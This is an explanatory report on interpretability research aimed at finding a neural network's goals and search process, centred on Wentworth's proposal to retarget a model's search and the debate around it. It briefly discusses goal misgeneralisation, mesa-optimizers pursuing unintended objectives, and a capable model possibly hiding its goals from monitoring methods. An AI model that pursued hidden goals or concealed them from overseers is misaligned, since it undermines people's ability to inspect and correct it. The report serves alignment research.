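# Looking for a Model's Goals and Search Process Instead of Its Individual Behaviours

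## What counts as a goal or a search inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network compute its outputs. Researchers usually pick one behaviour, such as adding two numbers or refusing a request, and trace the parts responsible for it. Some researchers propose looking first for the parts that hold a model's goal and the parts that search for plans, since those parts would shape what the model does in situations nobody has tested. In the best-known version of this proposal, John Wentworth's "retarget the search" (2022), people would then align an AI by pointing its search process at a target they choose.

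Looking for a model's goals and search process can work only if the model has them. "Goal" and "search" are loose enough terms to fit almost anything, so we first need to define them and describe the tools researchers use to find them.

### Networks, activations and training

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of simple calculations. The input numbers can represent the pixels of an image, the pieces on a chessboard or the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The multipliers are the network's weights, and they stay fixed once training ends. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular input are its activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and makes one forward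 pass for each token it writes.

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the layers of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream, which carries a vector of activations at every token position. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, and blocks of ordinary neurons mostly transform the information at each position. Each part adds its output to the stream, so researchers can remove or replace one part's contribution and see what changes later in the model.

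Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve a score. For a language model, the score is usually how well it predicts the next token. In reinforcement learning, the network is an agent whose outputs are actions in an environment. The environment returns rewards, and training adjusts the weights to raise the agent's expected total reward. The designers choose the score, but they don't design the computation that the network learns to achieve it. Once training stops, the reward no longer changes the weights. The agent then computes its actions from its inputs and weights, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to the reward.

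If a neural network contains a goal or a search process, it need not be located in one place. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a single neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore often look for directions in the space of activations, which are particular combinations of many neurons, rather than a "goal neuron".

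### Three tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each one with a fact (say, where a piece will move next), fit the classifier and test it on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may not use it, as Barez and colleagues point out, or the probe may be reading something correlated with it. *Searching for Search*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of a "king safety" probe on a chess network that might actually be reading the number of pieces on the board. A very flexible probe can even compute the answer itself. The usual precautions are to keep probes simple and to check how well the same probe does on random labels.

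Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input to see whether the output depends on them. If *M* is a measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, the effect of a part is *M* on the normal run minus *M* on the run with that part's activations replaced. A large effect shows that the output depends on those activations, but not what the part computes. The effect can be small even when the part normally contributes to the output, because other parts may compensate.

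Steering changes activations during a forward pass to shift behaviour in a chosen way. In the simplest version, researchers average the activations over examples of each of two behaviours, subtract one average from the other, and add some multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. If behaviour shifts as they predicted, that direction in activation space has causal influence, but the model may not ordinarily use it to produce the behaviour. Steering's effects also depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model's architecture, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

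### Explaining one behaviour

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these tools to study a single behaviour. It traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name in a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, after Mary's grammatical role. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

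A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that carry out roughly these steps. At the second "John", some heads detect the repetition and record the position of the first "John". At the end of the sentence, a second group reads that record and suppresses attention to "John". A third group, the Name Mover Heads, then attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output. The researchers traced these steps backwards from the output using a refined form of activation patching, which swaps in values from a sentence with three unrelated names and tests one connection at a time.

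A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The full circuit here has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. With the remaining heads held at their average activations, it kept 87 per cent of the model's margin between the two names. If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. As this account predicted, an extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent.

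The explanation still had gaps. When the researchers disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for combinations of heads that would expose flaws in the circuit, and found some whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by nearly the whole original margin. They did not work out what the blocks of ordinary neurons contribute. These gaps remained even though a child can do the task and the model was tiny by the standards of 2022. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

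*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the general method as a cycle of splitting the network into components, forming a hypothesis about what each one does, and testing that hypothesis. None of these steps requires a view about what the model is aiming at. The name-picking circuit, for example, explains name-picking well without referring to a goal, but we can't use it to predict what GPT-2 would do with another kind of sentence.

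In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal square. They measured how close its moves came to the best possible ones and examined the model's activations for traces of its own position and the goal's. Asking about aims is attractive because knowing where the agent is trying to go would explain many moves at once, including moves in new grids. The risk is that no part of the network plays the role of an aim, in which case the question has no answer there.

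### Search, in a small example

An ordinary route planner shows what an answer to this question would look like, if there were one. A* (pronounced "A-star") is a procedure for finding the shortest path through a network of points. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced it with the example of cities and roads.

Suppose a driver at town A wants to reach town G. One road leads from A to B (20 km) and another from A to C (30 km). From B it is 90 km by road to G, and from C it is 50 km. In a straight line, G lies 75 km from B and 45 km from C. A* gives every town it has reached a score,

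*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the distance travelled so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go, here the straight line. B scores 20 + 75 = 95. C scores 30 + 45 = 75. A* therefore continues from C, although the road to B was shorter, and reaches G with a total of 80. It can stop there without ever examining the road from B to G: no road is shorter than the straight line, so any route through B must cost at least 95.

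The example has a goal (G), a comparison of options (95 against 75) and a heuristic (the straight-line estimate). A heuristic is a quick rule that suggests good moves, or guides a search, without working out the consequences in full. The straight-line estimate saves work but does not determine what counts as success. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds the shortest path whenever the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. An estimate of zero everywhere also meets this condition, but the search will then generally have to examine more towns.

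Suppose the destination is instead a town D, 40 km beyond B by road. In a straight line, D is 35 km from B and 60 km from C. B now scores 55 and C scores 90, so the same procedure heads for B instead and reaches D after 60 km. Only the goal and the estimates that depend on it have changed. A search that can be redirected this way is called retargetable.

A signpost at A reading "G: turn for C" would send drivers the same way as A* does on the first trip, but it doesn't compare routes. If the road from C to G closes, the signpost will still point to C, while A* with an updated map will find the 110 km route through B. A neural network could be a very large collection of heuristics like this signpost, tuned to the situations that came up in training. In familiar situations, such a network could look just like a planner from the outside.

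A network that does search need not resemble A*. *Searching for Search* notes that people usually search among constraints rather than listing complete solutions and scoring them one by one. For example, a chess player looks for the threat that any good plan has to deal with, and a traveller knows that a long trip will involve a flight before deciding where to go. Someone who looked for a list of candidate solutions in such a process might find none and wrongly conclude that there was no search. The goal can also take different forms. It is a location in A* and a function that scores positions in the tree searches of game-playing programs, and nobody knows in advance what it would be in a search that a network had learned. This report therefore defines search broadly, as generating and comparing possible plans, or parts of plans, against a goal.

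### Acting as if, and representing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential definition in this area. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the structure of the computation, not its results. A bottle cap, the paper's example of something that fails the definition, keeps water in the bottle very reliably because its designer optimized it to, but the cap itself runs no search.

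Training is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and its score the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being a proposed opposite of *meta*), and its objective the mesa-objective. The term means that the algorithm the network runs is a search, not that the network contains a separate little agent.

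Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the designers want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. The 2019 paper illustrates an inner alignment failure with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in training, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk competently to a red object instead of a door. Researchers now usually call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

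Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the one that an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, at a stretch, because "behave exactly as this object behaves" fits any object perfectly. Having a behavioural objective is therefore no evidence of a goal representation, which means activations or weights that specify what a network is trying to bring about and that steer its choices. The maze with blue doors doesn't show whether an agent has a goal representation either. If the agent heads for a red object, we learn that it is responding to the colour red and not to doors, but not whether it holds a target and plans a path to it or simply has a reflex that turns it towards red pixels. The two kinds of agent would behave differently in some harder maze, perhaps one where the path to the red object first leads away from it, but no finite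 set of mazes can rule out a large enough set of reflexes.

This is the main reason to look inside the network. The definition is demanding, however. The paper that proposed it assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network might pursue a dangerous, coherent goal through a process that no one would call search.

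### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers use "planning" to describe quite different findings, some of which establish far more than others. The grading below is this report's own way of distinguishing them, not an established scale.

1. *A probe can decode information about the future.* The activations at the moment of choice contain something about later moves or words. On its own this is cheap. The present often settles what comes next, so a probe may be predicting the future from a description of the present, much as an onlooker could.

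2. *The network uses that information.* When researchers alter the representation of a later step, by patching or steering, the present choice changes to suit. That is look-ahead: using internal representations of future moves to choose the present one. A driver who has memorised the single route A–C–G and picks a lane with the next turn in mind would satisfy this claim without weighing any alternative.

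3. *The network compares alternatives.* It represents at least two options, one of which it goes on to reject, and its choice depends on how they measure up. Good evidence would locate the losing option and show that making it look better reverses the decision. Search, in the sense used here, begins at this claim.

4. *The goal is a separate input that researchers can change.* They alter the goal representation and nothing else, and the network competently pursues the new goal. Retargeting depends on this. A chess network might compare moves very well and still fail here, if the aim of winning is built into every part that judges a position.

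5. *The same process serves many kinds of task.* A route planner with one road map built in can accept any town as its goal, but that is all it can accept. A general-purpose search takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. A* itself comes closer to this than the route planner does, since it runs on any problem that someone has written out as a network of points and costs; Hart, Nilsson and Raphael mention telephone routing, circuit-board layout and theorem-proving. A network would also have to do the writing out.

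The claims are ordered by ambition, and a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A thermostat has a goal that anyone can change by turning a dial, but it compares no plans. A network could likewise move by reflex towards whatever location some group of activations specifies, and so appear to satisfy the fourth claim without the third. Evidence of a changeable goal is therefore evidence of a retargetable search only if there is separate evidence that the network compares options.

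Negative results deserve caution at every level. *Searching for Search* points out that an experiment meant to test whether a network generates candidate plans only tests whether it generates them in a format the chosen method can read.

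## What does the proposal to retarget a model's search say?

John Wentworth set out the proposal in a short blog post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). People who design alignment schemes, he observed, tend to describe a complicated training arrangement, remark that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, and then go back to the arrangement. He argued that if the tools were good enough, people could skip the arrangement and set the AI's goal directly. The method has three steps:

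1. Find the model's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the model's search process.
3. Make that concept the goal of the search, by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input.

Retargeting the route planner in the previous section took one change, from town G to town D. A trained network has no labels showing where the destination goes or which activations represent which town, so finding them is most of the work. Suppose developers have trained an assistant on users' ratings, and its search looks for answers that users will rate highly. The assistant may also have a concept of what users intend, because intentions help to predict ratings. Retargeting would make the search aim for what users intend instead of a high predicted rating. The assistant would keep its knowledge and its ability to plan.

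A simpler hope is that training on human ratings will attach the model's goal to the right concept without anyone looking inside the model. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gave this roughly a 10 per cent chance of working. He expected the model to contain the right concept. But human raters make systematic errors, so a concept that predicts the ratings, errors included, fits the training data better than the concept of what the raters really want.

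### What the model has to be like

The proposal assumes that the model contains a general-purpose search. Many readers misunderstood what Wentworth meant, so he wrote a follow-up the same month, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), to explain. Such a search has to handle a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment, but it doesn't have to solve every problem that someone could write down, which would take far too much computation. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce anything like it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it probably won't in the systems that matter.

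The other assumption is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds learn roughly the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If so, a model trained on our world should learn concepts that people can recognise, perhaps including one they would want to aim the model at. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) says that the closer a model's representations are to human concepts, the less effort it takes to specify a target for retargeting.

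Wentworth's usual example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who started with slightly imperfect measurements can soon predict nothing about individual molecules. The only facts that still help with prediction are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all have to summarise the gas with those quantities. The example makes a good case for concepts like temperature, but the argument from collisions doesn't carry over to "what the user intends".

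Wentworth accepted that either assumption could fail. He argued that many of the complicated schemes could then fail too, because interpretability might not work at all on a model whose concepts people can't recognise. He also suggested that a system without a retargetable search might be less dangerous, but this is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, which is still an open question.

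### Refinements

The post describes the three steps as a bare version of the proposal. A model may have no single concept that matches what people want, in which case researchers would have to express the target by combining concepts the model does have. They would have to find out by experiment which targets are easy to express. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier than "human values".

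He also expected people to retarget the model regularly during training, starting while its search was only partly formed. Otherwise the model might become capable and misaligned before anyone changed its goal. But an early model may not yet have learned the concept that people want to aim it at. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, raised this problem in a comment on the post and suggested that a good sandbox, a closed environment for the young AI, might get developers through the period before it learns the concept.

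An exchange with Shah in the same comments led to a further refinement. Shah asked about a system in which one part sets goals, hands them to a search, and then acts on the results. He asked what would happen to the part that decides what to search for next. He also asked why, if people could replace that part with a fixed goal without crippling the system, training wouldn't already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward.

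Wentworth's answer is to change only the search's "outermost call", the goal that all the subproblems serve. A search can call itself to solve those subproblems. *What's General-Purpose Search* gives the example of someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, who might first look for a way to Sacramento or San Francisco. The same method can solve this smaller problem with different endpoints. A search that works this way constantly changes its own goal. If researchers overwrote the goal every time, the search could no longer work on getting to Sacramento and would never find a route to Seattle. Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly be built like this and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it were. He still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training, with search in a minor role.

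The two also disagreed about whether the method would work on a person. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, because employers already give people tasks as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and people work out how to do them. He admitted that most people run on habit most of the time, and that a person with one hard-wired goal would be very different from a normal human.

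In comments on the 2025 update, one person argued that human values are spread messily through the whole mind, in habits, principles and ways of resolving conflicts. This commenter thought that with a century of research, an edit might get someone to work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes, but they would then go back to acting on their own values. Another replied that people can easily work out what they would do with completely different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than their ordinary ones. The second commenter concluded that the ability to plan must be largely separate from a person's goals, at least on short timescales.

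The first commenter accepted this for short tasks and asked about someone alone on an island for 50 years. To make progress on a hard problem, that person has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. Eventually they will ask why they are working on this problem, and it is hard to see how an edit could remove that question without damaging the thinking they need to solve it. This seems to me a serious difficulty for the proposal, which needs a goal that lasts. A search that accepts temporary goals is much more plausible, but finding one in a model wouldn't show that the model also stores its lasting goal in a single place.

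### Why outer alignment remains

Wentworth argues that if the three steps succeed, they eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people write the model's goal themselves and it no longer matters what goal training put there. But this argument covers only behaviour that passes through the search. If the network also has reflexes like the signpost in the previous section, changing the search's goal will leave them as they were after training.

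People still have to choose the right goal, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth sees this division as the proposal's main attraction. He thinks other schemes tend to move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, whereas retargeting removes one hard part and leaves the rest visible. He recommends it as a baseline for thinking about the remaining problems, but doesn't think it is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could cause an irrecoverable failure. A weaker system brings a different risk. If it copes badly when its concepts change, a target written in the old concepts may stop working.

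How wrong can a target be before it becomes disastrous? *The Plan − 2023 Version* gives a partly reassuring answer. Let *U*(*x*) be how good an outcome *x* really is, and *V*(*x*) the score that the target gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount *ε*. If the search picks the outcome *v* with the highest score, and *u* is the outcome that is really best, then

*U*(*v*) ≥ *V*(*v*) − *ε* ≥ *V*(*u*) − *ε* ≥ *U*(*u*) − 2*ε*.

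The search therefore loses at most 2*ε*, however powerful it is. Small errors become disastrous when the target is close to what people want in most situations and far from it in a few. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet nail factory judged by the number or weight of its nails, measures that both work tolerably well until somebody tries hard to maximise them. When planners judge the factory by number, it makes huge numbers of useless tacks, and when they switch to weight, it makes a few useless lumps of metal.

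*V* must stay close to *U* in every situation, including ones nobody has imagined. Wentworth thinks definitions this robust are possible because a few already exist, such as mutual information. If an engineer ensures only that a device's radio leakage has zero correlation with its secret signals, an adversary can still recover the secrets with more elaborate statistics. If the leakage has zero mutual information with the signals, no statistical method will recover them. Nobody has a definition this robust for human values or user intention, and checking an approximate one across every situation would be about as hard as finding it.

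### Does the model have a suitable concept?

Some critics accept that models learn human-like concepts of trees and chairs but doubt that this extends to values. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, and may be natural for humans but not for AIs. On this view, how people's values develop as they learn and reflect also depends on how human minds work, so an AI that had such a concept could still extend it to new cases in a way no human would.

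A model may also have several concepts that roughly match a human one. A reader of *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) raised this objection with Thane Ruthenis, whose own agenda relies on natural abstraction. The reader said that a model can divide up the same world in many ways, and that which of these concepts it learns depends on its training. Ruthenis conceded that "human values" might be this muddled, but he expected other targets to be more definite, such as corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to let people correct the AI or shut it down) and doing what the person giving an instruction means by it.

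Switching to a less ambitious target helps with this objection and fits Wentworth's guess that user intention is easier to express. But it leaves some of the difficulty to the user, who may intend something harmful or not know what they want.

### Tools that only partly work

Shah preferred the complicated schemes for a more practical reason. In his comment on the 2022 post, he argued that they "degrade gracefully" as interpretability tools get worse, while retargeting can't use weak tools at all. His example was debate, a scheme in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. If the tools can show only whether particular neurons are active, one debater could still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. But knowing that some neurons are related to pathogens would not let anyone find a search process or replace its goal.

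Wentworth agreed that this was one of the main points the choice depended on. Another commenter suggested, as a partial answer, that people who could detect a search and read its target, but not safely change it, could retrain the model with different settings. They might not need to finish each run, as long as the target became stable early enough to check. This method removes the need to edit a goal, but retraining is expensive and still requires tools good enough to read the goal.

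*The Plan − 2023 Version* makes a different case for partial progress, arguing that even a slightly better understanding of a model's concepts would improve interpretability in general and help people ask better questions. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't answer Shah's objection, which was about what the retargeting scheme itself could do with half-finished tools. A capable model might also hide its goals from any method of reading them.

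### Detecting objectives

If knowing a model's goal is useful even when nobody can change it, researchers can aim just to detect it. *Trying to Isolate Objectives* describes an early attempt to look directly for the structure that corresponds to a reinforcement-learning model's objective, instead of building up to it from small circuits. Colognese and Jose (2023) turned the idea into a research agenda in *High-level interpretability*. They define an objective as the criterion an agent's internal action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome.

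This definition is broader than Wentworth's proposal requires, because the mechanism could be a search, a set of heuristics or a mixture. In a chess engine the criterion is the function that evaluates positions, and in a thermostat it is the stored temperature. Colognese and Jose hoped to find properties that all objectives share and then scan networks for them. An overseer could use the result as a training signal or to stop a model before it acted. Detecting an objective might be useful even if nobody could interpret it, since a sudden change in it would be a reason to shut the system down and investigate.

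Researchers tried a simple version on networks that steer a mouse through mazes. One network had learned to find cheese in varied positions. A second had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A third had random weights. The researchers trained probes on about 1,500 maze images to read object locations from the networks' activations. In the middle and later layers, the cheese's location was easier to read in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. The cheese-seeking network carried little information about a red gem, which was irrelevant to its task.

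Colognese and Jose could correctly guess from these scores that the mouse was after the cheese and not the gem, but they had to supply the list of candidates. The method can't distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. It also failed to identify the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all the networks represented that location. The experiment shows that the cheese's position can be read where Colognese and Jose expected to find an objective, but not how the network uses it. Other researchers had already redirected one of these mice by changing activations, which is stronger evidence.

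The authors also corrected their account of what the probes measured. Probe scores measure how easily a simple classifier can read the cheese's location from the activations. The authors had treated the scores as a stand-in for mutual information between the activations and the location, but a reader pointed out that the original image always contains at least as much information about the cheese as any later layer.

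David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a wider project of the same kind. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting the door to be open. The log would include goals among other attitudes, but it would not by itself let anyone change those goals. He thinks a full log is a long-term project but expects partial progress to be possible.

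### Finding only the target, or building the search

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis proposed leaving the search alone and interpreting only the world model, the part of an AI that represents how things are. Many other parts of the AI have to use the world model, so Ruthenis expects its contents to be stored in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole world model at once. Heuristics and goals don't need a common format, so researchers might have to decipher them one by one.

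With a readable world model, people could train the AI towards the exact concept they wanted. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new decision-making part on top of it or write a search by hand. The last two options avoid any goals the original AI had picked up.

Ruthenis acknowledged that the evidence for a single, orderly world model was mixed. A technique called ROME can edit a language model so that it treats the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The edited model gives answers consistent with this when asked about the tower, but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed both sets of answers. Ruthenis suggested that researchers had not yet found the world model, or that a unified one appears only in more capable systems, but neither explanation is evidence that one exists.

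By September 2025 Ruthenis had moved from reading world models to building them. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes compressing a large, varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language that people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis hoped that the shortest description would also be well organised, because repetition would make it longer. The result would be a store of knowledge with no agent attached, which people could use to work on alignment or other problems. Ruthenis thought three to five years might be enough, but described one of the three main subproblems, how to divide raw data into suitable datasets, as almost untouched.

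In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes noted that retargeting would also work if human programmers built the search themselves. He had in mind model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and a value function that rates its options. The programmers would know where the values are stored because they wrote that part of the program. They would still need to find the right concept in the learned world model, and could then set its value very high.

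This version does not assume that training produces a search, but most of the other difficulties remain. Byrnes listed the difficulties of choosing a concept, handling cases where the concept stops applying cleanly as the AI learns, and identifying the AI's own intentions from inside. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he wrote that his plan of this type had "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". He worried most that people would set the AI's desires once, and that the AI would then keep learning and meet options its designers never considered. He was also uneasy about giving an AI a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

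### The plan since 2022

In the 2023 version of his yearly research plan update, Wentworth puts retargeting near the end of the path, after researchers understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. He describes this as a middling route among many possible ones, and says he works on obstacles that would block most of them. He considers abstraction the main obstacle.

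Wentworth criticizes existing interpretability researchers for choosing neurons, or directions in activation space, as units of meaning because these are easy to measure. The chosen units then turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth takes this as a sign that researchers have picked the wrong units, while many people conclude that networks are irreducibly messy. He hopes for a theorem that would show which structures inside a trained network correspond to which structures in the world. Even with such a theorem, he notes, retargeting would work only if training reliably produced general-purpose search.

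The main result so far is the mathematics of what he and his collaborator David Lorell call natural latents. A natural latent is a summary of a system that meets two conditions. First, many separate parts of the system each contain enough information to work out the summary. Second, once an observer knows the summary, learning about one part gives no further information about the others. The energy of the gas roughly fits, since an observer can estimate it from many small regions of the box. The conditions specify what information a good summary should contain, but they are much less specific about how a network would store it.

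The December 2025 update reports that the overall plan had changed little. Work on natural latents had taken up most of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the focus shifted to finding the next "foothold", though Wentworth wrote that the researchers did not yet know what it would look like. One line of work is to study physical systems and learn which summaries suit them. The other is to study how trained networks represent such summaries, which he described as much less well understood. Some commenters thought the approach tried to jump from a few simple examples to a general theory of concepts. More than three years after the original post, the research was still focused on the theory needed for the proposal's first step, recognising a concept inside a network.

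## Should we expect trained networks to contain general-purpose search?

Even with a complete theory of concepts, people could retarget a model only if training had given it a search process. Training could produce a planner, a large collection of heuristics, or some mixture. Wentworth, building on the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, gave reasons to expect a planner. Shah and others doubted it, mainly because search takes a lot of computation. Most of these arguments date from 2019 to 2022, and experiments on small networks have since tested some of them.

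### One goal or every goal

Imagine an agent that moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, on a 20 by 20 grid with some walls. If its goal never changes, it can store the distance from every square to that goal, which takes 400 numbers. At each step it moves to the neighbouring square with the smallest number, so it never has to plan. If the goal can be any square, this method needs 400 such tables, or 160,000 numbers.

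The straight-line distance works for every goal without a table, because Pythagoras's theorem gives it for any two squares. For a goal 12 squares across and 5 up, it is √(12² + 5²) = 13. The shortest route takes at least 17 moves, and more if walls are in the way, but A* needs only an estimate that is never too high. A short search procedure and this one rule can therefore replace all 160,000 numbers. But searching is slower. With the table, the agent looks up at most four numbers per move, while A* may have to examine a large part of the grid before the first move.

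If the walls can change too, there are 2⁷⁶⁰ possible layouts, because each of the grid's 760 borders between neighbouring squares may or may not have a wall. No table could cover them all, so the agent has to work out a route from the map it is given or rely on rules of thumb that sometimes fail.

### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training tends to lead to simple solutions, and that a search is a compressed version of all the plans it can produce. They suggested that a network trained on one long, complicated maze might learn to solve mazes in general, because a maze-solving procedure can be shorter than a list of every turn.

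Wentworth gave a reason for this preference in *What's General-Purpose Search*. If a solution depends on only some of the weights, the others can take almost any value without affecting it. A compact solution therefore takes up more of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to find it.

Varied tasks add to the pressure. Hubinger and colleagues made this point with a small model. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still in play. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a search that can supply *x* bits of its own each time the network runs. The rest goes into tuning behaviour directly. If there are *N* situations and each needs its own behaviour, training has to divide the direct tuning among all of them, but the search can apply its *x* bits to whichever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

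(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, so a further bit of search is worth building as long as it costs less than *N*. To take some made-up numbers, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With 2 situations, the best amount of search is a single bit, and it hardly helps: each situation gets 500.5 bits instead of 500. With 200 situations, training should spend everything on search, which raises the total for each from 5 bits to about 32.

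Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. I think its most doubtful assumption is that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. For example, a driver who knows that motorways are usually fast can use that in every city. Heuristics that carry over like this would let a network handle many different situations without searching.

Wentworth used the same fact as an argument for search. Search is practical only with good heuristics, so general-purpose search would be hopeless if every new goal needed new ones. But many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar does well to pick a free slot first and settle the details later, whether they are planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday. This approach would be less useful to someone with plenty of time. Wentworth argues that such heuristics exist because limits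 on time, money and speed apply to nearly everything people try to do in the same world.

A search could also generate heuristics as it needs them. The best-understood method is problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze turns the shortest path into a straight line, which gives the distance rule on the grid. One reader, Leon Lang, objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because the solver has to know which constraints to ignore, and that already takes some understanding of the problem.

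Wentworth's last argument is that a search process can call itself on subproblems, such as getting to Sacramento on the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A search with one hard-wired destination can't do this, so even a network with a single final goal would benefit from a search that accepts other goals. In a comment, Ruthenis added that agents keep facing situations they couldn't have memorised a response to. When failure in those situations is fatal, selection favours generality directly, and not just because general solutions are compact. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

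### The cost of searching

In his comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah gave two reasons to doubt that trained networks contain general-purpose search. The first was that general-purpose search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it weak. The second was that a model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans, and changing the goal that ranks them may not achieve much. For example, if an assistant thinks of only ten answers, all flattering to the user, changing its goal can at best make it choose the least flattering one.

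Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and gave A* as an alternative. Shah said he had A* in mind too. He argued that its heuristics are specific to the setting and the goal, so people would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and he didn't see how they would find a new heuristic. Wentworth answered with problem relaxation and with heuristics that depend only on the environment.

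Shah then raised the case of a system that is just a search with one fixed goal. He asked why training wouldn't fill the search with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth had in mind the kind of system described in the previous section, whose search repeatedly generates its own subgoals. Shah accepted that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply there, and said that recursion was the main thing he had overlooked. By the end, the two largely agreed about what a retargetable network would look like, but not about whether training would produce one.

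Another commenter in the same thread illustrated the efficiency argument with Stockfish, a leading chess engine that combines search with many speed-ups designed for winning. Suppose its goal were instead to maximise its pawns, which in practice means keeping as many of its original eight as possible, since a player can never gain one. The rules of chess and the basic tree search would carry over, but the estimates of who is winning would not, and the stored tables of perfect endgame play would need to be recomputed from scratch. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process, and that such heuristics multiply a search's speed rather than adding a little to it.

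A second commenter replied that the AIs that matter most will be the ones that generalise well, and those can't be too specialised. The first answered that even general minds are much better at some things than others. People are good at pursuing status and poor at making large cubes of iron, although they could devote themselves to either. The first commenter thought an AI retargeted at human values might therefore work, but lose out to AIs still pursuing the goals they had trained for. The second agreed that this could happen but was less worried, and expected that people with retargeting tools could use them on all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough.

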